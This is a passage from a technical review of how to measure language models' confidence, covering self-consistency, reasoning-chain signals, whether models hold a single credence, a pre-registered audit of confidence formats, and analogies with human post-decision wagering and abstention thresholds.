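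Asking the model to judge its own answer usually worked better. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind called P(True). They show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability it assigns to "True". On consistent errors, P(True) scored 0.53 to 0.75, beating semantic entropy in seven of eight comparisons and average token probability in six. A probe trained on the model's activations scored higher, at 0.75 to 0.86, when Tan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset.

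This is evidence against ignoring a model's self-evaluation altogether. The model's judgement of a finished answer contains information that the spread of its answers lacks, which fits the second-order account of Gemma's ratings. Combining the two can also help. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved on short-answer tasks when the model saw several of its own samples before judging one.

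A model's answers can agree closely and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and found that the model was wrong 48% of the time when agreement was above 0.8. This figure is approximate because, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) points out, the data came from runs that students submitted without recording the exact model version. Some of the agreement also depended on the order of the options. Shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the model often favoured a particular letter.

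Voting shows the same weakness. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, the most common answer in a large sample will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond problems for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, because a few problems improved a lot. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found the same split in newer OpenAI models, where voting helped on easy questions and did nothing or some harm on hard ones.

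Althoubi asked whether reasoning makes errors more consistent. Qwen3 lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the model, so he could compare each of two versions, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with itself. He drew eight answers per problem on five benchmarks and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give the answer *a*. If six of eight answers are wrong, with four giving "12" and two giving "15", then *C* is (12 + 2) / 30, or 0.47.

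Reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, *C* rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on competition maths and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA-Diamond. The result also held in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could make on problems where both modes failed at least twice. This check matters because models that reason fail on fewer and probably harder problems, which might have explained the difference.

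Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement therefore remained a useful signal. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC for the smaller model was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without. It was also the strongest single signal Althoubi tested. He weighted the votes by other confidence signals in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none significantly beat a plain majority vote.

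### Saying something and its being true

Even a perfect measurement of the distribution shows only how likely a model is to give an answer, not how likely that answer is to be true. Either probability can be high while the other is low. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that knows nothing about the subject and picks at random will be right about three-quarters of the time. A model that knows all 74 and picks evenly among them will always be right, yet each answer has a probability of only 1.4%, and the semantic entropy is high, at 4.3 nats, because the question has many right answers and not because the model lacks knowledge.

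Multiple choice has a related limit, because nothing in a model's output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction *K* of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If *a* is its accuracy and *c* the chance of a correct guess, the best possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}, \qquad K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

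The first term is the share of right answers that the model knew. The second covers the lucky guesses, which can only tie with the wrong answers. Althoubi found that Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond right, which makes the ceiling about 0.73. Its agreement scored 0.605, which is poor, but less so than if the maximum were 1. Any comparison between open questions and multiple choice has to allow for this lower ceiling.

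### Token confidence in reasoning models

In a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer mostly reflects a conclusion the model has already written down. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict correctness. For Qwen3 8B, the weight on answer probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. He concludes that a more probable answer predicts an error when the model reasons. This is probably too strong, because the weight describes what answer probability adds beyond the other five signals, and it can be negative even if more probable answers are more often right overall. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative with reasoning on or off.

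Researchers have therefore looked for uncertainty along the whole chain of reasoning. One method, DeepConf, scores how concentrated the model's predictions are at each token, averages these scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and takes the lowest average as the chain's confidence score. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) checked what this score measures by sampling 16 chains for each of 500 maths problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and comparing right and wrong chains for the same problem.

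On competition problems, DeepConf's score had an AUROC of 0.585, while ranking the chains from shortest to longest had an AUROC of 0.715. On grade-school problems, the two were about equal (0.625 and 0.636). After Mallappa removed the part of DeepConf's score that chain length could predict, its AUROC fell to chance on both sets.

The minimum of a fluctuating quantity tends to be lower over a longer stretch, because there are more chances for a dip. Averaging over a long window would reduce this effect if the fluctuations were independent, but token confidence drifts slowly, so the averages still dip. Mallappa showed this within single chains. When he extended the measured stretch from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest average fell by 0.74 on the competition problems. Shuffling the tokens, which removes the slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

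This test is better evidence than the drop to chance. A model may write more when it is uncertain, so removing everything related to length could also remove some real uncertainty. The study also covers only one small model, and only 31 of the competition problems had both right and wrong chains to compare.

Length explains other signals too. In Althoubi's data, the number of hedges in Qwen3 8B's reasoning predicted correctness on competition maths with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after he controlled for length. But length is not a dependable substitute, since its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower outside the maths set in all eight models he tested.

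In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose counting the tokens at which two models disagree. They began with an existing method that multiplies the probabilities of selected tokens in the reasoning. When they replaced those probabilities with a constant, calibration generally improved, so the number of selected tokens seemed to matter more than their probabilities.

Their own method runs a second model over the same reasoning and compares the two models' predictions for every next token. It counts the tokens where the predictions differ by more than a set threshold, as measured by a standard distance between distributions. Confidence is 95% with no such tokens and falls by nine percentage points for each one, to a minimum of 5% at ten or more. Across four maths benchmarks and eight models, the method had an average calibration error of 13.0%, compared with 32.7%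 to 42.4% for standard scores based on token probabilities over the whole chain of reasoning.

Much of that improvement could come from the scale, because average token probabilities occupy a narrow range while the count spreads confidence from 5% to 95%. Ranking right answers above wrong ones would be a harder test, since poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A longer chain also gives two models more chances to disagree, so Mallappa's control for length is as relevant here as it was for DeepConf.

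The method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. When Li and colleagues had two outside models read reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.2, the calibration error was 14–16%, compared with 32–40% for stated confidence. In 2023, Shrivastava and colleagues also used an outside model, ranking GPT-4's answers by Llama 2's confidence in its own answers to the same questions and keeping the highest-ranked ones. Averaged over every possible cut-off, accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 80.5% when they ranked by GPT-4's stated confidence. Llama 2's probabilities help predict whether GPT-4 is right because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, not because they measure GPT-4's internal state. A model's own answer probabilities may be predictive partly for the same reason.

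## The view that there is no single internal uncertainty to report

Sceptics doubt that a language model has a single internal uncertainty to report. Stated confidence, answer probability, agreement across samples and abstention may each depend on different things the network computes. If so, a stated 90% may or may not match each of the other measures, but there is no further fact about whether it matches "the model's uncertainty". A signal can still be useful without measuring anything inside the model that gave the answer, since Llama 2's probabilities help to identify GPT-4's mistakes.

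### What it would be for a model to have a degree of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In the tradition that Frank Ramsey began in 1926, they measure a person's credences by the bets that person accepts. Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains has a credence of 70% in rain. Herrmann and Levinstein argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that this method suits language models badly. A model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

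They suggest looking inside the network for a representation that meets four standards. It should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, meaning it respects logic and probability and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence. It should be uniform, so that one method of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output.

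The evidence available to Herrmann and Levinstein in 2024 was discouraging. One set of probes for truth was over 80% accurate on simple facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A model might track the truth by different means for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of them.

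Another account treats a credence as a useful description of behaviour. On this account, if we can predict what a model will do by supposing that it is 70% sure of something, then it has that credence. This condition is easier to meet, because the description could fit even if nothing in the network encodes the 70%.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally, as a mental state that helps to explain what the model does. They think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that the usual methods might fail to measure credences even if models have them:

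- A stated confidence is one random draw from the many that the model could have given.
- Agreement across samples depends on settings the user chooses. A low temperature makes almost any model consistent.
- Answer probabilities belong to tokens, while credences belong to propositions. If a model gives "Yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence.

The objections to stated confidence and agreement are manageable. A researcher can collect many reports, and Keeling and Street themselves suggest sampling at the temperature used in training. The objection to answer probabilities is harder to meet, partly because a model can give different probabilities when someone rewords the question.

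Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how the probability of the same answer changes with the prompt before it, using answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence rating. The ranking of answers by probability changed too, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 on the same answers, so it looked better than answer probability measured after the bare question but worse than answer probability measured after the original prompt.

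Much of this difference may have little to do with belief. A chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer improbable however sure the model is. Telling the models to give a short guess accounted for most of the change in AUROC. But the result still shows that the probability of a free-text answer is not defined until someone chooses a prompt.

### The October 2026 audit

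The most direct evidence for the sceptical view comes from *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, an audit by Ghosh, Kumar and Garg. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and pass marks before they saw the results. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on maths.

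Each model expressed its confidence in three formats. It gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If all three formats expressed one stable quantity, they should rank the answers in a similar order. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 for each pair of formats. The correlation was +0.13 between the number and the label, −0.07 between the number and the decision to answer or pass, and +0.25 between the label and that decision.

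One reason is that the models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But that can't explain why they passed on 26.8% of those highly rated items. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two in three, so a model that was 90% sure and acted on it would never pass. Either the number isn't the probability it appears to be, or the models didn't base the choice on it. The smallest models may also have failed to follow the scoring rule.

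The researchers also compared stated confidence with agreement across ten samples and with a probe. Before recalibration, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe was only 0.086. Agreement and the probe usually correlated moderately, but this is weak evidence that both reflect the same underlying belief, because the researchers had trained the probe to predict how much the sampled answers would differ in meaning.

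The probe may not have detected an internal estimate. Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make the same prediction from the words of each question, giving more weight to rarer words. At the earliest layer where the probe was informative, it did no better than the classifier in 12 of 24 valid combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 for factual recall. Probes at their best layer beat the classifier in all 24, though choosing the best of 21 layers makes the probes look somewhat better than they are.

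On average, the probes became informative about 7% of the way through the network for recall and 28% for maths. A sceptic could take this as a sign that models track uncertainty by different means in different subjects, contrary to the uniformity standard. But word counts mostly matched the early signal for recall. The pre-registered test also passed only narrowly, and the clearer result came from a follow-up that the researchers designed afterwards.

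### Reliability and resolution

The audit also shows why a good calibration score can mislead. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If we group answers by stated confidence, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

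Here $n_k$ of the $n$ answers are in group *k*, $p_k$ is their confidence, $a_k$ is their accuracy, and $\bar a$ is the accuracy over all answers. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies are from $\bar a$, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy on the questions.

A model's stated confidence can become less well calibrated and still be much more useful. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right. If it states 50% confidence every time, reliability is a perfect 0, but resolution is also 0, and the Brier score is 0.25. Now suppose it states 90% for 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 10% for the other 50, of which 10 are right. The stated confidence is ten points off in each group, so reliability worsens to 0.01. But the groups' accuracies are 80% and 20%, so resolution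 rises to 0.09 and the Brier score improves to 0.17.

After recalibrating the three signals, Ghosh and colleagues found the same trade-off in the 842 test questions for which they had all three. Stated confidence here means the five labels.

| Signal | Calibration error (ECE) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
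| Agreement across samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had about twice the calibration error of stated confidence but also about twice the resolution, and it had the best Brier score. The models got 28% of these questions right, so a signal that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have a resolution of 0.202. Stated confidence reached about 16% of that and agreement about 31%. Even the 16% may be an overestimate, because the researchers recalibrated each signal separately for each model and question set, and some of the resolution could come from differences in difficulty between the sets.

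### Confidence before and after answering

Two confidence ratings can also differ because they answer different questions. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that a reasoning model asked for its confidence before it starts can only estimate how often it would solve that problem. Once it has finished, it can judge the particular solution it wrote. In symbols, with *x* for the question, *z* for the reasoning and *ŷ* for the answer, the two quantities are

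$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{correct} \mid x, z, \hat y)$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. Before it starts, its stated confidence should be 60%. If six attempts in ten go smoothly and the other four run into difficulty, it might reasonably state 90% after a smooth attempt and 15% after a difficult one. All three numbers can be correct, but the later two, weighted by how often each occurs, should average to the first. Here, 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%.

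Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give both ratings. They rewarded the early rating for matching the share of attempts that succeeded, and the late one for matching whether that answer was right. On question sets outside the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model made small adjustments, raising its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

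When the researchers swapped the two rewards, the late rating was less well calibrated in all six comparisons on outside question sets. The expected calibration error of the larger model's late rating rose from 0.025 to 0.143 on graduate-level science questions. The smaller model did about equally well either way on new problems from the maths dataset used for training.

This kind of difference doesn't support the sceptical view. A student may be 60% sure of passing before an exam and 90% sure afterwards, and we don't conclude that the student has no degree of belief. Disagreement between signals counts against a single quantity only if the signals concern the same answer and draw on the same information.

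A stronger objection is that some models respond wrongly to new information. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 maths problems with misleading evidence. Its average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly in the same test, from 92% to 88%. Supporting evidence raised confidence in both models.

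### Noisy signals and more capable models

Defenders of a single internal uncertainty can reply that the audit tested small models, which may lack a stable way of reporting their confidence. The 7-billion-parameter base model used two of the five labels almost exclusively. A model can have a good internal estimate and still report it poorly, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites earlier work that found informative probes in small models whose ratings were nearly useless.

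Noise could also explain weak correlations. If two signals depend on one quantity and are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that quantity. Two signals that each correlate with it at 0.5 will correlate with each other at 0.25, the same correlation the audit found between the labels and the choice to pass. Ghosh and colleagues also found no feature of the question, such as its length or the presence of digits, that reliably predicted within individual question sets when stated confidence would exceed agreement. This mildly supports noise over a second systematic quantity as the explanation.

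Noise can't easily explain the correlation of −0.07, since two signals that both rise with the same quantity should not correlate negatively. But that figure combines five models and six question sets, so it can obscure differences between them. A model that gives high ratings and also passes often would lower the overall correlation.

The best evidence for one quantity comes from more capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred one hidden number *z* for each case, between 0 and 1, and used it to predict outputs they had held back. For a yes-or-no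 decision, their formula was

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where *a* and *b* are fixed for each type of decision. The only thing that varies between patients, say, is *z*.

The predictions accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the held-back outputs for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number gave no detectable improvement. Stated probabilities were also relatively good measurements of *z*, especially in the strongest models.

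Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives many patients the same 30% chance of having a disease. If the patients it chooses to treat turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions reflect more than the stated 30%. The researchers found such information in clinical tasks, but the amount was small for the strongest models.

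These results are good evidence that strong models behave as if they had credences about events. They are less direct evidence about confidence in an answer, because a model could have a coherent view of a patient's risk and still judge its own answers poorly. A single number that predicts the outputs may also summarise the patient's case more than any state of the model. If all 16 outputs depend on the patient's age and blood pressure, one number could predict them all even if the model works out each output separately. Such a number would be enough for someone who treats credences as useful descriptions, but not for someone looking for an internal representation.

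The coherence of models' probabilities also varies across models and prompts. Probability theory requires that the chance of rain tomorrow equal a weighted average of the chance if a storm arrives and the chance if it doesn't. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models against this rule. Two frontier models satisfied it to within about two percentage points on average, while other models had inconsistencies that persisted when the researchers reworded the questions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that the coherence of forecasts about the same financial events depended on the prompt. Forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the prompt mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two.

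Size alone doesn't guarantee convergence either. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between stated confidence and answer probability tended to rise with model size in base models but stayed flat or fell in instruction-tuned ones. The result for instruction-tuned models may only reflect that the larger ones gave nearly all their answers a probability close to 1. Zhang and colleagues also tested much smaller models than the ones that did best in Smolin and Wilder's tests.

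### What pattern would favour one quantity

Since one noisy quantity and several separate ones can both produce weak correlations, the pattern matters more than the size. Take four signals: a numerical rating, a verbal label, agreement across samples and answer probability. If they depend on one quantity and are otherwise unrelated, then

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second signals, and so on. The three products are equal because each one multiplies together all four signals' correlations with the hidden quantity. For example, if those correlations are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, every product is 0.096. If the rating and the label instead correlate at 0.6, agreement and answer probability correlate at 0.6, and all the other pairs correlate at 0.2, the products are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04. One quantity can't produce that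 pattern without help from something else that the paired signals share.

Stated confidence and the probe should be compared across answers to questions of similar difficulty. In the audit, recalibrating both separately for each model and question set raised their overall correlation from 0.086 to 0.83, but Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of that agreement to some sets being harder than others.

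A single factor behind a model's self-ratings can also reflect a habit of responding. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applied factor analysis to models' ratings of themselves on seven dimensions of competence and feeling. Factor analysis looks for hidden quantities behind a set of correlations. Most models' ratings needed more than one factor, but those of several smaller models needed only one. A model that gives high scores to every question would produce that result without any unified self-assessment.

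Kumaran and colleagues favour a position between a single internal uncertainty and none. They propose a shared internal state with two partly separate components, one closer to producing the answer and one closer to evaluating it. In Gemma, activations just before the answer contained almost all the information that stated confidence and answer probability share, along with additional information. However, stated confidence and answer probability come from the same network, so it isn't surprising that a probe with access to thousands of activations can predict both.

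Kumaran's abstention results are better evidence that models have at least two internal quantities. After he removed what stated confidence shares with answer probability, what was left still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Stated confidence and abstention therefore seem to share something that answer probability lacks. That could be a second internal quantity, or an effect of the similar prompts Kumaran used for the confidence rating and the decision whether to abstain.

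## Whether a bet reveals more than a statement

A bet seems more trustworthy than a statement because the bettor loses something by being wrong. If that is true of language models, asking a model to stake points on its answer could reveal uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't show. Psychologists have debated the same idea in people, whose bets turned out to depend on their attitude to loss as well as their confidence.

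### Three experiments with bets

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed post-decision wagering as an objective measure of awareness. A participant makes a decision, then bets a small or large amount that it was right, winning that amount if it was and losing it otherwise. The researchers assumed that people who know they are right will bet high.

Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two main reasons for preferring bets to reports. The first is that people may not bother to report their confidence precisely, and money gives them a reason to. The second is that words like "aware" and "confident" mean different things to different people, whereas a bettor only has to understand the bet. Koch and Preuschoff (2007), in *Betting the house on consciousness*, welcome bets because asking people about their awareness disturbs it.

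Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* describes a participant, GY, who had blindsight. After a brain injury, he could detect things in part of his visual field while insisting that he saw nothing there and was guessing. He judged whether a faint pattern was present and was right 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But he bet high on only 48% of his correct judgements. When he consciously saw a stimulus, he did bet high.

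In the second experiment, people memorised strings of letters such as XMTVR. They then learned that the strings followed hidden rules, and judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They were right 81% of the time, but bet high after only 45% of their right decisions and 32% of their wrong ones. With stakes of 1 and 2, betting this way earns about 0.92 per decision, compared with 1.24 for betting high every time.

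The last experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks, two that make money on average and two that lose it. The participants came to favour the good decks, but usually drew at least 30 cards from them before they bet aggressively. When the researchers instead stopped every ten cards to ask participants what they knew about the game, the delay disappeared. Persaud and his colleagues concluded from the three experiments that people can make good decisions without being aware of it.

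### What a low bet can mean

The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that no behaviour can measure consciousness directly. A bet depends on what someone thinks of their decision, which may differ from what they experienced. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, add that simple learning algorithms can learn to bet profitably without being conscious. Seth's objection is serious for a measure of sensory experience, but it matters much less here, because a measure of a model's confidence should pick up the model's judgement of its own answer. The other objections concern how confidence turns into a bet, and they apply to models too.

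Colin Clifford and colleagues asked whether GY could have based his bets and his judgements on the same sensory evidence. Their model used a single noisy signal for both and reproduced his behaviour. Persaud replied that wagering doesn't assume two sources of evidence. If GY used one source, Persaud finds it hard to explain why he used it well when judging but poorly when betting, unless he lacked awareness.

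Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher offered an explanation: most people dislike losing an amount more than they like winning it. Suppose someone has a chance *c* of being right and can bet a large amount *H* or a small amount *L*. On average, the larger bet earns more than the smaller one by

$$c(H-L) - (1-c)(H-L) = (2c-1)(H-L)$$

Betting high raises average winnings whenever *c*, the probability that the answer is right, is above one half. Someone who cares only about average winnings should therefore bet high above that point, and at exactly one half the choice makes no difference. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, the bettor should bet high only when *c* is above λ/(1 + λ). The same threshold applies to a model that loses λ points for a wrong answer in Wang and colleagues' test. For a person who weighs losses double, the threshold is two-thirds. It is also two-thirds for a neutral bettor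 who gains one point for a right answer and loses two for a wrong one. If either of them bets low, an observer can't tell whether they doubted the answer or disliked the risk.

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested this account. In their model, the bettor compares the odds of being right with the ratio of what the larger bet adds to the pain of losing and to the pleasure of winning:

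$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} > \frac{\text{loss}(H)-\text{loss}(L)}{\text{gain}(H)-\text{gain}(L)}$$

If pain and pleasure both grew in proportion to the amount lost or won, this ratio would be the same for every size of bet. Fleming and Dolan instead set the pleasure of winning an amount *V* at $V^r$ and the pain of losing it at $sV^t$, with *r* smaller than *t* and both below one. Larger bets then require more confidence. For example, with *r* = 0.8, *t* = 0.9 and *s* = 2, the confidence needed to choose the large bet over a 50p bet is 69% when the large bet is £1 and 72% when it is £10.

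Thirteen people saw brief, masked strings of letters, decided whether each was a word, and bet on their decision. They could bet 50p or a larger amount, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block of trials. As the larger amount rose, people bet it on fewer of their correct decisions, although they were just as good at recognising words. Estimates of the loss weight *s* ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 and averaged 2.74.

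Raising the stakes mostly changed how readily people bet. But when the strings were hardest to see, larger bets also separated right decisions from wrong ones less well. On a scale where zero means no separation, the score fell from 0.91 with £1 bets to 0.50 with £10 bets. The model didn't predict this drop, and its cause is unclear. So higher stakes can make the measurement worse as well as shift the threshold for betting.

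Loss aversion of this size could account for GY's bets. Suppose a bettor is right 70% of the time, uses one normally distributed signal both to decide and to bet, and weighs losses 2.7 times as heavily as gains. This bettor would bet high only when the chance of being right is above 73%, which happens on 48% of correct trials, the same figure as GY. So the 48% is also what we would expect from someone who makes full use of the evidence, though this doesn't prove that GY was aware of anything. His bets after errors are more informative, because the loss-averse bettor would bet high on only about a quarter of those.

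Bets can also carry some information without being profitable. In the grammar experiment, the difference between 45% and 32% gives an AUROC of 0.565, so the participants could tell their right decisions from their wrong ones slightly better than chance. Remigiusz Szczepanowski argued in 2010 that failing to bet advantageously doesn't show that people completely lack awareness. Measuring only whether people maximised their winnings doesn't distinguish weak knowledge from none.

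Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, proved that post-decision wagering measures awareness if and only if the bettor is rational, is neutral about risk, and has no prior expectation about which answer is coming. They also note that for such a bettor, always betting high earns as much on average as betting high only when aware, so even an ideal bettor has no financial reason to reveal that they are guessing.

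### Separating confidence from attitude to risk

Varying the stakes can help. Suppose the larger bet adds *g* to a win and *l* to a loss. A person bets high if

$$\frac{c}{1-c} > \lambda\,\frac{l}{g}$$

A researcher can raise *l* until the person switches to the small bet, which shows the ratio of loss to gain at which they are indifferent. That ratio is the person's odds divided by λ, so it doesn't give the odds alone. Someone who is 80% confident and weighs losses double has odds of 4 to 1 and switches when *l* is twice *g*, but so does someone who is 67% confident and weighs losses and gains equally. To tell them apart, the researcher also needs bets with a known chance of winning. If that chance is 80%, the first person still switches when *l* is twice *g*, while the second switches when it is four times *g*.

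This works only if a person's attitude to risk is the same in both settings. Persaud accepts that the value people place on money is a limitation, and suggests control experiments with the same participants. However, *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* describes a version of the Iowa task in which people's separately measured risk aversion did not correlate with the risk aversion in their bets. Risk aversion explained only part of the gap between good choices and good bets. Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks later found that changing the payoffs, or asking for confidence ratings instead of bets, could eliminate the delay before people bet well.

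A better solution is to use a bet with no possible loss. Dienes and Seth had students judge letter strings, then try to win a sweet either by relying on their judgement being right or by drawing one of two cards, one of which won. The students couldn't lose sweets either way, so a dislike of losses couldn't affect their choice, and anyone more than 50% confident should rely on the judgement. Dienes and Seth compared this gamble with ordinary bets of one or two sweets and with a choice between "guess" and "sure".

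| Method | Low-confidence responses | Gap in accuracy between high and low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bet of one or two sweets | 63% | 10.5 points |
| Stated "guess" or "sure" | 46% | 15.2 points |
| No-loss gamble | 28% | 17 points |

The bets were no better than plain statements at separating right judgements from wrong ones. In the betting group, more risk-averse students appeared to know less about their own accuracy, while the other two methods showed no reliable link with risk aversion. In the no-loss gamble, students who chose the cards were still right about the letter strings 58% of the time, which suggests that some of them knew more than they thought. But Dienes and Seth told students who had no preference to choose the cards, and a slight, unnoticed leaning towards the right answer could produce a figure like that.

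With more cards, the same method can measure how confident a person is. If two cards in three win, a person should rely on their own judgement only if they are more than 67% confident in it. Their confidence equals the chance of winning with the cards at which they switch between their judgement and the cards, regardless of how they feel about losing.

### Steering and instructed thresholds

Abstaining is a language model's closest equivalent to a low bet. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use confidence when deciding whether to abstain. In the first of four phases, they collected answers and confidence, and in the second they allowed abstention. GPT-4o's answer probability was by far the best predictor of its abstentions. An increase of ten percentage points in that probability cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, an effect around ten times as large as that of the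 question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

In the third phase, the researchers tried to change confidence directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They then steered Gemma on new questions along the difference between the two groups' average activations. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

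The effect is very large, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. These probabilities averaged 64% and 12% in the high group, and 29% and 27% in the low group. A direction that represented only a lower tendency to choose the abstain option would separate the groups just as well.

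Their follow-up analysis has the same difficulty. It attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so a shift of probability away from abstaining is nearly the same as the outcome the analysis is trying to explain. The accuracy figures don't settle the matter either, because steering changed how often Gemma answered far more than it changed its accuracy on the questions it answered. At one extreme, Gemma answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right, while at the other it answered 93% and got 53.7% right.

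In the fourth phase, the researchers gave the models a confidence threshold for answering, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The prompt asked the model to estimate silently the chance that its answer was right, to answer if this chance was above the threshold, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for advice. This resembles varying the stakes, since any penalty for a wrong answer implies a threshold, but here the model doesn't have to work out the threshold from the payoffs.

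GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its answer probability from the first phase still predicted which questions it would withhold. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was as likely to abstain as to answer was

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

where *c* is its answer probability after temperature scaling, and both are in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = c$. With an answer probability of 80%, GPT-4o was already at the point of indifference when the threshold was 46%. When told to answer above 50%, it needed an answer probability of about 82%.

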